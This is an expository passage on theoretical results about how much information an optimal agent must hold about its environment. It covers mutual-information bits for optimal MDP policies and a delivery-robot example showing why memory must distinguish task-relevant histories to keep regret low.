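Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an agent must know about its environment to act optimally for a single goal. For a fully observed MDP with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and a uniform prior over transition probabilities, knowing the optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. This is because there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that depend only on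 the current state, and by symmetry each is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, whereas a full model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. The result holds for any reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant.

Nayebi's result on memory comes closest to the delivery robot's problem. Suppose the robot's latest ride failed. If eight of its ten rides have succeeded, it is almost certainly in the reliable building, and the next ride has about an 80% chance of working. If only two have succeeded, the chance is about 20%. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish these two histories must bet the same way after both. After one of them, it loses three quarters of the achievable success rate, so its average regret over the two is about 0.375. To keep regret low on such bets, the robot must therefore keep track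 of which building it is in. This applies only to differences that affect the tasks, so a robot that never has to enter the storeroom can do just as well without knowing what is in it.
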